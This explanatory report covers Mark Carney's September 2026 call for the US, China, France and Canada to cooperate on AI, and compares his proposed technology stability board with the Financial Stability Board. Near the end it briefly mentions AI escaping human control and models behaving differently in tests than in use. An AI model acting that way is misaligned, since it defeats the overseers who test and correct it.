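# Carney's call at Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon for the United States, China, France and Canada to cooperate on AI

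## What was the Saint-Pierre meeting, and why was it held there?

On Sunday 20 September 2026, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney met French president Emmanuel Macron in Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon, a small French territory off the south coast of Newfoundland. At their joint news conference, Carney called for the United States, China, France and Canada to cooperate on artificial intelligence (AI), according to The New Indian Express' *France's Macron, Canada's Carney announce closer ties* (2026). He said these countries led the field and had to cooperate if AI was to be safe and effective.

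Carney, a former governor of the Bank of Canada and of the Bank of England, became prime minister in March 2025. Macron has been president since 2017, and in June 2026 he hosted the summit of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, at Évian. Carney calls both Canada and France middle powers, his term for states that have influence but are not superpowers. Under his proposal, they would cooperate on AI with two superpowers, the United States and China. Much of the argument about who should oversee AI concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

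Carney and Macron used the meeting mainly to assert their independence from Washington. Both governments had strained relations with the US president, Donald Trump, and wanted to show that they stood together. But Carney also called that day for cooperation with Washington on AI.

### The islands

Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon has about 5,800 inhabitants and lies about 4,300 kilometres from mainland France. Sources put its distance from Newfoundland at 20 or 25 kilometres. Apart from France's Caribbean islands, the territory is all that remains of the French possessions that once included large parts of present-day Canada and the United States. Its cod fishery has declined. Blick's *Macron et Carney défient les menaces de Trump* (2026), a report from the Swiss news agency ATS, describes high prices, a shrinking population and a rising sea.

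The location was somewhat convenient for both leaders. Macron arrived on the Saturday evening for a three-day stay before the United Nations General Assembly in New York, and he had other business there. He visited the village of Miquelon, where some of the 600 residents have begun moving to new houses a kilometre and a half from the old site because of the water, and promised to speed up the project, aiming to move half the village by about 2033. Carney was due in New York on the Monday and chose to join Macron on the way. But paNOW's *Carney heading to Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon for meeting with Macron* (2026), a Canadian Press report from the morning of the visit, called the meeting "mostly symbolic", and both governments had presented it as a show of unity and respect.

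Macron's office pointed out that no Canadian prime minister had ever made an official visit to the islands, according to Howard (2026) in *Prime Minister meets French President in Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon*, a report for the Newfoundland broadcaster NTV. No French president had visited since 2014. The territory also gives France a maritime border with Canada. Carney's office published a summary of the meeting, *Prime Minister Carney meets with President of France Emmanuel Macron* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), which described the islands as what makes France a neighbour of Canada and as a strategic link between Canada and Europe.

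### Tariffs, the 51st state and a map

Trump had put Canada under pressure for much of his second term. In ABC News' *Macron and Carney to hold talks* (2026), the Associated Press reported that the Canadian government was trying to depend less on the United States because of his tariffs, his demands for economic concessions and his repeated talk of making Canada the 51st US state. Carney's government has strongly rejected the idea of a 51st state but has had less success with the tariffs. By September 2026, Reuters was describing an "increasingly acrimonious trade war" in Chronicle.lu's *Macron, Carney Pledge Closer Ties in Atlantic Island Meeting* (2026).

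Over the long US holiday weekend that ended on Monday 7 September, Trump posted a map on his social network, Truth Social, without explanation. According to CNA's *Trump sparks fury with post of map with Canada, Iceland* (2026), it showed the United States, Canada, Greenland, Iceland, Mexico and the Caribbean covered by the US flag and labelled "United States of America". The flag also covered Central America and the French territories of Guadeloupe, Martinique and Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon, which lies off Newfoundland.

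Trump had posted the map by 7 September, when The Express Tribune published *Trump posts map appearing to show North America, other territories* (2026), at least thirteen days before Carney landed. The New Indian Express, in its report of 20 September, dated the post to "Monday", which a reader could take to mean the 14th.

Europeans also had reason to take the map seriously. Trump had threatened for months to seize Greenland, a semi-autonomous territory of Denmark. Shortly before the Saint-Pierre meeting, he announced a deal that would expand the US military presence there and leave the island under Danish control. Macron welcomed the deal on the Saturday, saying that it respected Danish sovereignty and international law and that anything that eased tensions was good. He was brisker about the map, saying on arrival that Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon was obviously French and that he regretted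 some people's "strange ideas" on the subject. When reporters asked again, he replied that he did not have to reaffirm the point every day.

It is unclear whether the map led Carney and Macron to meet at Saint-Pierre. Carney's office announced the visit on 13 September, six days after the first reports of the map, in *Prime Minister Carney to visit Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon to strengthen ties with France* (2026). The announcement does not mention Trump or the map, and the timing alone does not prove a connection. The visit's meaning by the time it took place is much clearer. Diplomats told Reuters that the post had given it symbolic weight, and Macron promised a strong message with his Canadian guest. The Canadian readout ends its account of the day's ceremony with the two leaders reaffirming the sovereignty of Canada and of the French territory, which allies would have little reason to put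 in writing unless someone had questioned it.

### The offer from the European Union

On 16 September, four days before the meeting, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission (the executive of the European Union), gave her yearly State of the Union address to the European Parliament in Strasbourg. Carney sat in the front row. She wanted to take the relationship with Canada "to the highest level possible" (Aiello, 2026, *EU wants ‘to bring the relationship with Canada to the highest level’*), and she proposed making it possible for Canada to become the EU's first associate member.

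An associate member would be closer to the EU than an ordinary partner but not a full member. Von der Leyen spoke of deeper cooperation in defence, technology, energy and the Arctic. But the EU's treaties provide for no such status, as Ynet's *EU opens door to Canada as first 'associate member'* (2026) pointed out, so the two sides would have to work out what Canada would get and what it would give in return. Carney said Canada was not looking to become a full member, according to MTL Blog's *The EU wants Canada to be its first 'associate member'* (2026).

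In his speech to the Parliament on 17 September, Carney welcomed the smaller proposal, an association with the EU, and cited polls in which, he said, an "overwhelming majority" of Canadians supported it (The Brussels Times, *Canadian PM welcomes proposed EU Association*, 2026). He argued that closer ties with Europe would ensure that no single country could control Canada's markets or undermine its sovereignty, apparently referring to the United States. Blick reported that Trump responded by promising to retaliate with sanctions.

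Carney came to Saint-Pierre almost directly from Strasbourg to meet the leader of one of the EU's largest members, and the Canada–EU relationship was among the first subjects in the readout. Associate membership of the EU was still only an offer at that point. On 30 October, Carney set June 2027 as Canada's target for becoming an associate member, according to Euronews' *Canada aims to become EU's 'associate member' by June 2027* (2026).

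### The day, and what the leaders agreed

Macron was waiting at the airport when Carney's plane landed around midday. They shook hands and embraced, and both posted video of the greeting on X. Carney wrote "Good to see you, my friend" in English and French, and Macron wrote about friendship, sovereignty and the freedom to decide.

They then held a working lunch and afterwards spoke to the press. Carney talked about climate change, the erosion of democratic norms and new threats to sovereignty, and concluded that the time had come to strengthen ties. Macron described France and Canada as two great, independent nations that wanted to remain so. Carney made his proposal on AI during these joint remarks.

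The programme closed with a wreath-laying at the memorial to the islands' volunteers for Free France, the movement that kept fighting Germany after the French government signed an armistice in 1940. Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon joined Free France in 1941, a history that suited two leaders who wanted to talk about sovereignty.

The practical results, as Carney's office set them out in the readout, were these:

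| Field | What Carney and Macron did |
|---|---|
| Space | Directed their space agencies, defence ministries and industries to develop and share infrastructure, such as launch systems and ground equipment for reception and control |
| Defence, aerospace and wildfire management | Agreed to deepen collaboration |
| Energy | Agreed to strengthen cooperation on energy security |
| Trade | Welcomed a new partnership between the Canadian Chamber of Commerce and its French counterpart, CCI France |
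| The islands and Atlantic Canada | Asked the Regional Joint Cooperation Commission to expand its work on trade and economic integration, the energy transition, climate resilience and early warning, and cross-border security |
| AI | Emphasised that leading AI nations, Canada and France among them, must collaborate |

The most concrete results were on space and regional cooperation, where the leaders gave tasks to existing bodies. Even there, the readout contains no sums of money or deadlines. On trade, the leaders applauded an agreement between two business organisations. Merchandise trade between France and Canada was $15.2 billion in 2025, up nearly two thirds in a decade, and about two thirds of it was French exports to Canada.

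Macron wanted more on energy than the meeting produced. The war in Iran had disrupted supplies and raised fuel prices in France. On the Saturday, he had spoken of concluding agreements to ship more Canadian liquefied natural gas to Europe's Atlantic coast. Canada exports the gas mainly to Asia, and the French government hopes to change that. After the lunch, Macron could announce only that the talks had opened the way to further discussions aimed at concrete deals.

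AI got less than any of these. It takes up one short paragraph out of eleven in the readout, and the second of that paragraph's two sentences is about Canada's reliability in emerging technologies generally. The leaders did not instruct any agency to act or set a date for a meeting of the four countries. The readout also does not mention the international body for overseeing AI that Carney had proposed only days before. AI had hardly figured in the plans either. The Canadian Prime Minister's announcement of the visit listed topics including aerospace, energy, critical minerals, quantum technology, satellites and supercomputing, but AI appeared only in a quotation from Carney about the relationship with France.

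Carney and Macron had discussed AI at the Évian summit in June, and the readout presents the September exchange as a continuation of those talks. But Carney seems to have used a press appearance to propose an idea to other governments rather than to announce the result of a negotiation.

Canada and France made more concrete commitments touching on AI in Paris three months earlier. On 12 June 2026, during Carney's visit, the two leaders announced a General Security of Information Agreement, which covers how each country handles the other's secrets. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) said that, once in force, it would make it easier for the two countries to exchange classified information in defence, space, aerospace, cybersecurity, AI and maritime systems. It would also open more French defence and security contracts to Canadian firms and give those firms more chances to take part in advanced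 research.

The June agreement is narrow, covering what two NATO allies may show each other and their contractors, mostly to support the defence industry. It contains no promise about how either country will make AI safe. It also depends on a level of trust that neither government has with China and that both were finding harder to take for granted with the United States.

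## What did Carney and Macron say about AI?

Carney's call for the four countries to cooperate seems to have taken up only a sentence or two of his remarks to the press. No recording, transcript or account from the Élysée, the French president's office, has come to light. The evidence is a handful of news reports in several languages and the Canadian readout, which Carney's office published the same afternoon. These sources agree on the general idea but differ on how much Carney was asking for, and from whom.

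### The versions

The fullest quotation published that day is in *França, Canadá, EUA e China devem "unir forças" por uma IA "segura"* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP's Portuguese-language service, published in Estado de Minas. Carney described France, Canada, the United States and China as nations "at the forefront of AI". He said they needed to join forces to ensure *regulamentação adequada* (adequate regulation) and that AI was safe and effective.

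AFP's English story was vaguer. In the version The New Indian Express printed, Carney "proposed" that the four countries work together on AI. The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN used a similar verb, "suggested", in *法國屬地會馬克宏 加拿大總理卡尼：全球新威脅下加強合作* (2026), and mentioned neither regulation nor a framework. SETN's summary adds little evidence because it follows AFP's English story so closely that it probably derives from it.

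Nine days after the meeting, the Russian state news agency Sputnik published a longer version on its Chinese-language site, in *加拿大跻身“AI前沿四国”？* (2026). In it, Carney first said that Canada and France both recognised how deeply AI affects their people. He then said that "only four countries in the world" were at the front of AI development, and that they had to work together to establish "the right framework" and make AI safe and effective.

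Sputnik gave no source for the quotation, which appeared in a commentary that questioned Canada's place among the leaders. The word "only" made Carney's claim easier to attack. Sputnik also had Carney listing fishing, security and energy as areas for cooperation, but AFP's English story attributed that list to Macron. Both men may have given it, or Sputnik may have mixed them up. But the remark about AI's effect on people would be an odd thing to invent, so Sputnik may have worked from a recording or a fuller agency report.

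The Canadian Prime Minister's readout, the only official account among these sources, is the least specific about the four countries. According to the readout, Carney and Macron emphasised that leading nations in AI, "of which Canada and France are two, must collaborate". That paragraph does not name the United States or China, and the readout gives no goal for the collaboration.

| Account | Countries | What they should do | Whose view |
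|---|---|---|---|
| Estado de Minas (AFP, Portuguese) | Four nations at the forefront, all named | Join forces for adequate regulation and safe, effective AI | Carney's |
| The New Indian Express (AFP, English) | The same four | Work together on AI | Carney's |
| SETN (Chinese) | The same four | Collaborate on AI | Carney's |
| Sputnik (Chinese) | "Only" these four | Establish the right framework and make AI safe and effective | Carney's |
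| Prime Minister of Canada (English readout) | Leading AI nations, with only Canada and France named | Collaborate | Carney's and Macron's |

None of these accounts specifies which language Carney spoke. He was on French territory, and he posted on X in both English and French that day. Reporters quoted other parts of his remarks in English, but Canadian prime ministers often switch between the two languages within a speech.

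If Carney made the AI remark in French, the word *encadrement* might explain why one translator wrote "regulation" and another "framework". French speakers use it for rules that keep an activity within limits (*encadrement des loyers* is rent control), and it comes from *cadre*, a frame. This is only a guess. Carney could equally have said "the right framework" in English, and AFP's Portuguese service could have translated it loosely. Either way, the published words are translations, so it would be unwise to conclude much from the difference between them.

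### Regulation or a framework

The choice of word would matter a good deal if it were Carney's own. Regulation usually means legal rules that a public authority enforces. To regulate AI jointly, the four governments would have to decide which systems to cover, who would inspect them and what would happen to a company that refused to comply. A framework could include all of that, or it could be just a set of voluntary principles, a shared testing method or a promise to warn one another about accidents. A government that rejected binding international rules might still accept a framework of this second kind.

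Even the Portuguese version doesn't specify whose regulation Carney meant. The four countries could join forces to ensure adequate regulation by writing one set of rules together, or by keeping their own laws and having their officials consult one another. The second would be far easier to arrange, and the reported words don't exclude it. It is also the safer reading, because the Canadian government's readout includes neither "regulation" nor "framework".

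The words "safe and effective" are more certain, because they appear in both the Portuguese and the Chinese quotations. They also resemble the theme of the AI discussions at the G7 summit at Évian in June, which Newsday reported as "ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence". Carney may have been reusing that phrase without "rapid", since the readout presents the Saint-Pierre exchange as building on the Évian discussions. If so, he was talking about putting AI to use as well as preventing harm. Nothing in the reported remarks suggests that he wanted the four countries to slow or pause development.

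The reports also differ over whether Carney made an offer. AFP's English story calls it a proposal, which other governments can accept or turn down. In both of the longer quotations, Carney says "we need to" join forces or work together. Washington and Beijing could agree with that or ignore it without having to answer Canada.

### Four leaders or the only four

If these are four of the nations at the forefront, there may be others, and the group could grow. "Only four" would leave out Britain, Germany, Italy and Japan, all Canada's partners in the G7, while including China, which is not a member. It would also leave out every EU country except France. That would be awkward for Carney to say three days after he welcomed closer association with the EU in front of the European Parliament. The readout avoids this problem by implying that there are other leading nations without specifying how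 many.

Sputnik alone is weak evidence that Carney said "only" in September. But on 8 October Macron named the same four countries, the United States, China, Canada and France, as those in the AI race and added that there were no others, according to Sina's *马克龙称法国已加入AI领域的角逐 “除了中美就是加法”* (2026). This makes it more believable that Carney used the word, though it does not prove he did.

In the versions that explain the choice, Carney picked the four countries because they were ahead in AI, a criterion China can meet whatever Canada thinks of its political system. He didn't cite shared values, whereas the readout describes the planned alliance between Canada and the EU as "anchored in common values". His argument seems to be that countries building the most advanced AI have to deal with one another even where they share little else.

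### A joint position or Carney's own

The news reports attribute the four-country call to Carney alone, while the readout attributes a more limited statement to both leaders. Together, they suggest that Macron agreed that leading AI nations must collaborate. They do not show that he agreed that day to name the United States and China or to seek common regulation.

France's support would have given the call more weight, because France is a permanent member of the UN Security Council and votes on EU legislation, including the EU's laws on AI. If the US or Chinese government wanted to know whether France had joined Carney's initiative, it would find only a general sentence about collaboration in the Canadian readout.

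According to the other sentence in the readout's AI paragraph, Carney "underscored Canada's role as a reliable partner" in developing emerging technologies responsibly. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) had used almost the same phrase in June, when it announced that the Évian summit would focus on Canada's role as a reliable partner in several fields, including AI. The sentence therefore looks like standard wording rather than a report of something new that Carney told Macron.

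Canada and France set out a formal joint position on AI on 26 September 2024, when Carney's predecessor, Justin Trudeau, met Macron in Ottawa and the two issued a declaration (Government of Canada, 2024). They called for a responsible approach to AI and said that their countries were working on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". They based this cooperation on shared values and promised to coordinate more closely. The Saint-Pierre readout contains no comparable joint text from Carney and Macron.

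### What Macron said

None of these accounts quotes Macron directly about AI at Saint-Pierre. The closest is the Canadian paraphrase, in which he and Carney jointly emphasised the need to collaborate. His reported words at the news conference were about other subjects, and his post on X that day, which Blick quoted in French, did not mention AI.

He had not emphasised AI the previous day either. When he arrived on the Saturday, he said the talks would strengthen economic and defence ties, according to AP's *Macron and Carney to hold talks on strengthening Canada-France economic and defense ties* (2026). He described Canada as a country rich in critical minerals and rare earths and a major producer of oil and gas.

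The lack of a quote from Macron on AI does not mean that he disagreed with Carney. Reporters had come to hear what the two men would say about Trump, and a short article could easily have left out a remark by Macron on AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Carney said in June that he had spent 45 minutes talking with Macron about AI on the Friday before the Évian summit. Carney also warned then that the summit would not produce a "mission accomplished banner", because the issues were complex.

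### AI as a matter of sovereignty

Carney also mentioned AI in another part of his remarks. The wording of that part is much more certain because The News International's *Canada and France deepen ties on defence, AI, space and critical minerals* (2026) quoted from his prepared text in English. Carney said sovereignty now "goes beyond being able to feed, fuel and defend ourselves" and also requires secure access to AI, semiconductors (the chips that AI runs on), critical minerals, payment systems, clean energy technologies, vaccines and space-based communications.

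Carney had a recent example of why countries worry about secure access to AI when someone else controls the supply. In June, a US government directive forced Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, to take its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. According to Newsday, Anthropic said the security concern behind the directive did not justify this. Carney responded that "it is never a good idea to have one option", Fortune reported on 14 June.

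The two passages are in slight tension. One presents Canada as a leading AI nation that wants to work with the United States, while the other presents it as needing protection against losing access to AI. The United States is the country most able to cut off that access. Both passages can be true, because Canada could be strong in AI research and still depend on American chips and models. A government in that position has good reason to want a say in how its supplier manages the technology.

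Secure access to AI and AI safety call for different policies. Secure access means finding alternatives to American suppliers, and Carney was looking to Europe for help. In the same remarks, he promised that Canada and Europe would build an alliance "so that we can live our lives as we choose". Making AI safe would require cooperation with the American companies and officials he wanted Canada to depend on less.

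The News International included the sovereignty passage but not the call to the four countries. An editor may have left the call out, or Carney may have added it as he spoke or made it in reply to a question. Officials normally check a prime minister's prepared remarks before he delivers them, so an unscripted call might commit the government to rather little.

Despite the headline in The News International, neither the article nor the readout describes any new agreement between Canada and France on AI. In the accounts of his call for the four countries to cooperate, Carney did not invite Trump or the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to talks, or suggest a date or forum for them. The accounts also do not show him connecting the call to the international body he had proposed days before.

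The readout mentions one next step, an agreement between Carney and Macron to continue their discussions in New York during the UN General Assembly, which American and Chinese representatives would also attend. But the plan was for the two leaders to keep talking to each other, and the readout does not list AI as a subject. The 2024 declaration was more definite, because in it Trudeau and Macron linked their cooperation to Canada's 2025 G7 presidency and to an AI summit that France would host on 10 and 11 February 2025.

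## What global AI body had Carney proposed a few days earlier?

Six days before he called for the four countries to cooperate, Carney proposed an international body to help oversee AI. He told Bloomberg News on Monday 14 September that there was "a need for coordination" and that "a technology stability board", "along the lines of the Financial Stability Board", would make sense (Platt and Dobby, 2026, *Carney Calls for Global Tech Body to Boost AI Guardrails*).

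Carney himself named the Financial Stability Board (FSB) as the model. The FSB coordinates national financial regulators. The G20, a group of the world's largest economies, set it up in 2009 after the financial crisis. Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018, so he knows well how it works and that it can't force any country to act.

Platt and Dobby write that the technology stability body would help oversee AI and ensure that it is safe. Carney also expected it to bring economic benefits, through "greater value creation and greater value delivery to people". He may have had investors in mind, since he was promoting Canada's AI strategy at the Canada Investment Summit in Toronto around the same time (Jones, 2026, *Carney pitches Canada's AI for All strategy to global investors*).

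These remarks don't specify which countries would join, whether AI companies would have seats, which systems the body would look at or what it could do about a dangerous one. Carney said "in our view", which suggests a government position, but he also said "ultimately", which suggests he doesn't expect the body soon.

### A week of warnings

Carney gave the interview during a public argument about whether AI could kill everyone. The week before, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, posted on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026) reports that Coxon wrote that people building the technology sincerely believed it could kill us all by the end of the decade.

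Leaders of the major AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said that development of the most advanced systems had to slow down, or humans might lose control of AI. Trump quickly dismissed the idea. Amodei also wanted the US government to waive antitrust law temporarily so competitors could discuss safety with one another.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, distrusted that request. He pointed out at an event in Toronto that antitrust laws exist to prevent cartels, and he thought a request to suspend them should make people question the motives behind it. He preferred to have models tested in advance by an independent third party that no single country or company controlled. Dave McKay, the chief executive of the Royal Bank of Canada, was more worried about access, because American companies were releasing their most powerful tools only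 selectively abroad. He said a country needed those tools to defend itself against cyberattacks.

Meanwhile, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on a standards body of their own. According to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority oversees brokers in the United States under the supervision of a government agency. Its member firms pay for it, and it can fine or expel them.

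Both ideas come from finance, but the companies' version would have the industry police itself, with some power to punish, while Carney's would bring governments together. If his version followed the FSB closely, it would have no power to punish anyone.

In his quoted remarks on the body, Carney did not endorse a slowdown, and his government was careful on the subject. On 16 September the AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing". Asked whether AI posed an existential risk, he replied, "We take all the risks seriously." He pointed to the $50 million that Canada had given its AI Safety Institute under its recent AI strategy, and announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in LawZero, a non-profit founded by the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to develop safe AI.

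### The lunch at Évian

Carney had been comparing AI with finance since June. On 14 June, just after a US order led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, he likened reliance on a few AI models to the systemic risks of the 2008 financial crisis (Stan, 2026, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis, warns of AI*). A risk is systemic when the failure of one institution can bring down others that depend on it.

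Three days later he joined the other G7 leaders at Évian for a working lunch with AI executives. Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman attended, and organisers had also invited the heads of smaller companies such as Cohere and France's Mistral, according to *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026).

In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, published the day before the lunch, Kirton (2026) wrote that two American shocks had made the leaders rethink AI regulation. One was the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, which exposed weaknesses in their computer security. The other was the order cutting off foreign access to the newest American models. Kirton also thought the companies had an interest in common rules because they did not want to satisfy eight different sets of national regulations.

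Altman spoke first among the executives. He called for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial analysis of AI's capabilities and dangers, and give countries a place to cooperate, PYMNTS reported. His colleague Chris Lehane told reporters afterwards that Carney had compared such a forum to the FSB, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

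Carney made the same comparison on the record in September. Lehane's comparison alone would be weak evidence, since he worked for the company promoting the forum and had reason to make it sound respectable.

Lehane also gave countries a reason to take part, saying that agreed standards would be a pathway to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). This was a strong inducement because the United States had cut off foreign customers days earlier.

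Amodei and Hassabis wanted the United States to lead a coalition on AI rules. Carney agreed that it could lead one, according to anonymous sources cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. The lunch produced no binding commitments. Trump called the meeting "excellent" and said people had to be careful with AI, but also that America was "leading China".

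PYMNTS reported that the executives wanted to leave China out, and Lehane spoke of a forum for democratic countries. *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Gomez, who sat beside Carney at the lunch, described a consensus on aligning standards "between the democracies".

This makes Carney's June comparison a little odd, because China, Russia and Saudi Arabia all belong to the FSB. He may have been thinking of how the FSB works rather than its membership. By 20 September, he was saying that China had to be part of the effort.

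### How the Financial Stability Board works

The FSB's predecessor was the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 created in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis. Its members were mostly rich countries, and a decade later, during a much worse crisis, that membership looked too narrow. In April 2009, G20 leaders meeting in London replaced the forum with the FSB, gave it a stronger mandate and brought in China, India, Brazil and other emerging economies.

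The Financial Stability Board today brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, and consults about 70 more (Financial Stability Board, 2026). All four countries Carney named at Saint-Pierre are members. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and specialist groups such as the Basel Committee, which writes standards for banks, also take part. A small secretariat in Basel, Switzerland, supports the work.

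A new standard usually starts with a request from the G20. Officials from the member countries study the problem, often with one of the specialist groups, and publish a draft for comment. The final text goes to the Plenary, which includes all the members and decides by consensus, so a majority can't outvote a member that objects. This tends to make the work slow and the texts cautious, but the governments expected to apply a standard have agreed to it first.

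Even then, the standard isn't law. The FSB's charter provides that it creates no legal rights or obligations. Each country has to put the standard into its own legislation or regulations, and its regulators then enforce it against its banks.

FSB members promise to apply international standards and to undergo peer review, in which officials from other countries examine how far a member has applied them. The FSB publishes the findings, as it did for the United States in 2013 and China in 2015. A poor review carries no fine, but it can embarrass a finance minister, and investors and foreign regulators can read it.

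The Financial Stability Board (FSB) was already using this method on a small part of the AI problem. In June 2026 it published a draft of 12 "sound practices" for banks and other financial institutions that adopt AI (Financial Stability Board, 2026). It "strongly encouraged" their boards and senior managers to refer to the practices, which is about as forceful as the FSB's wording gets on such matters.

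The United States took part in this willingly. In July, Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, invited comments on the draft and said the final report would be an American contribution to that year's G20 (Bowman, 2026, *Opening remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*). American officials were therefore working on AI in a body that includes China, despite the Trump administration's dislike of AI regulation. But the subject was how banks should use AI, which is much less contentious than how companies should build it.

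At the end of August, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England, went a little further in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. He warned that frontier AI could make cyberattacks worse and urged authorities to support the safe release of new models. Neither Bailey nor the FSB has authority over the companies that release them.

### An example: making big banks pay for their own failure

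During the 2008 crisis, governments rescued large banks with public money because they feared that letting them collapse would be worse. In 2013 the G20 asked the FSB to work out how such a bank could fail without a bailout. The FSB, which Carney chaired, published a draft rule in November 2014 and the final version a year later.

The rule covers the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. There were 30 at the time. Each must have enough "total loss-absorbing capacity", which consists of shareholders' money and certain long-term debts. If the bank fails, the authorities can write off those debts or turn them into shares, so that investors rather than taxpayers take the losses.

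The rule sets the minimum as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Government bonds may count for nothing, most mortgages for part of their value, and an ordinary business loan for its full value.

| | At least 16% | At least 18% |
|---|---|---|
| Banks based in advanced economies | From 1 January 2019 | From 1 January 2022 |
| Banks based in emerging economies | From 1 January 2025 | From 1 January 2028 |
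| Amount for a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets | $160 billion | $180 billion |

In 2015 the second row contained only four banks, all Chinese. China therefore accepted the same percentages as everyone else but got six more years to reach them. The FSB could bring those dates forward if the market for company bonds in emerging economies grew quickly enough.

Each government then wrote its own version, which could be stricter than the minimum the FSB had agreed. The US Federal Reserve required 18% from the start of 2019, three years early. The EU put both steps into a regulation it adopted that year, and Chinese regulators issued their rules in 2021.

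Carney would have good reason to want something similar for AI, because governments that often disagreed, including the United States and China, agreed on one number and mostly put it into law without a treaty. But agreeing on the rule took more than two years, and the last deadline falls more than 14 years after the G20 first asked for it.

### Does the comparison hold for AI?

The comparison with finance partly holds. A handful of companies build frontier AI, much as the global financial system depends on a few dozen banks, so an international body would know which companies to watch. Harm from AI could also cross borders, as it did in finance when bad American mortgages hurt European banks in 2008. Criminals can use a model to break into the computers of people far from the country where a company trained it.

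The FSB's lack of legal power might help too. A government that would never submit to an international AI regulator could still send officials to compare test results and agree on minimum precautions. Kirton found that G7 members had complied with 74% of their past commitments on AI and quantum technology, and the United States with 76%. Those rates are respectable for unenforceable promises, although governments tend to promise what they already plan to do.

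The greatest weakness of the analogy is that the FSB depends on national regulators that can already inspect a bank's books, demand more capital and, in the end, close it. The FSB only has to persuade them to use these powers in similar ways. Few countries have comparable regulators for AI. Trump's executive order on AI that spring, for instance, set up safety testing for the biggest American companies, but Axios described the testing as voluntary. Unless the United States and China each gave a domestic regulator the power to stop a dangerous model, a technology stability body could agree on excellent standards that nobody could enforce.

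Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) makes much the same point about the forum the executives proposed at Évian. Its examples also come from finance. National regulators made banks follow the Basel Committee's capital rules, and countries that ignored international standards on money laundering risked a blacklist that hurt them in financial markets. The commentary argues that without such enforcement, the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

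An AI body might use access to the best American models as a substitute for the blacklist. If countries had to meet common standards to get those models, as Lehane suggested, many would have a strong reason to comply. This would put pressure on countries that buy AI, but it would do little to restrain the United States, which supplies it, or China, which builds its own.

Another problem is what to measure. Regulators argue about how to weigh a bank's assets, but they can add them up and check whether the bank's loss-absorbing capacity comes to 18% of the total. Nobody has an equivalent figure for how dangerous an AI model is. Developers and governments test whether models can carry out cyberattacks or help to make weapons, but a model may behave differently in a test than in use, and a new model can make last year's tests useless. A technology stability body would have to revise its standards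 every few months. The FSB's timetable would be too slow for that, and so would its practice of making decisions by consensus.

Finance ministers compete for banking business, but hardly any of them gain from a global crash. With AI, by contrast, the American and Chinese governments each see a lead over the other as a source of military and economic power, and each may suspect that a safety rule is meant to slow it down. According to Kirton, all the G7 leaders wanted to stop China from winning the race in AI and quantum computing. The American and Chinese governments might still agree on narrower dangers, such as AI that escapes human control or helps terrorists, which would threaten every government. That is probably the best case for Carney's idea, but it would mean a body that does much less than oversee AI in general.

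The FSB also had the advantage of following a disaster. By April 2009, the G20's leaders already knew that banks could wreck the world economy. Carney was asking governments to build an equivalent body for AI before AI had caused a disaster on that scale.

### An earlier version of the idea

Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested adapting the FSB for technology before Carney did. *The AI Power Paradox*, their August 2023 Foreign Affairs essay, proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" that would work with national regulators to prevent AI-related crises and contain those that happened anyway. They thought the board should also deal directly with technology companies, which they compared to banks whose failure can shake the whole financial system.

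Besides this board, Bremmer and Suleyman proposed a separate scientific body, modelled on the UN's climate panel, to give governments assessments of AI's risks. They also thought that the United States and China would need something closer to arms control to avoid an AI arms race. Carney's reported remarks do not divide the work this way. If he meant one body to do all of it, he was asking more of the FSB model than they did.

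The idea could have reached Ottawa from their essay, since Solomon, Canada's AI minister, was the publisher of GZERO Media, a Eurasia Group company, before he entered politics. But there is no sign that Carney took it from there, and he had little need to, having run the Financial Stability Board for seven years.

### The body and the four countries

Carney's proposed technology stability body and his call at Saint-Pierre could be parts of one plan, although he does not seem to have said so that day.

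The two proposals would fit together reasonably well. The FSB grew from a small group that added countries once it needed them, and Carney may have wanted the four countries to start something that others could join later. The FSB's method would also suit the vague wording of his call, since the four governments could agree on "the right framework" and leave regulation to national law.

But the FSB has 24 countries and jurisdictions and answers to the G20, whereas Carney named only four countries on 20 September. A body run by those four alone would exclude nearly all the countries affected by the AI that the four build.

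It's also possible that Carney had no plan connecting the two and was making the case for cooperation wherever he had an audience. He kept making it after September, warning in November that the lack of any global system for governing AI was an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026).

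## Are these four countries the leaders in AI?

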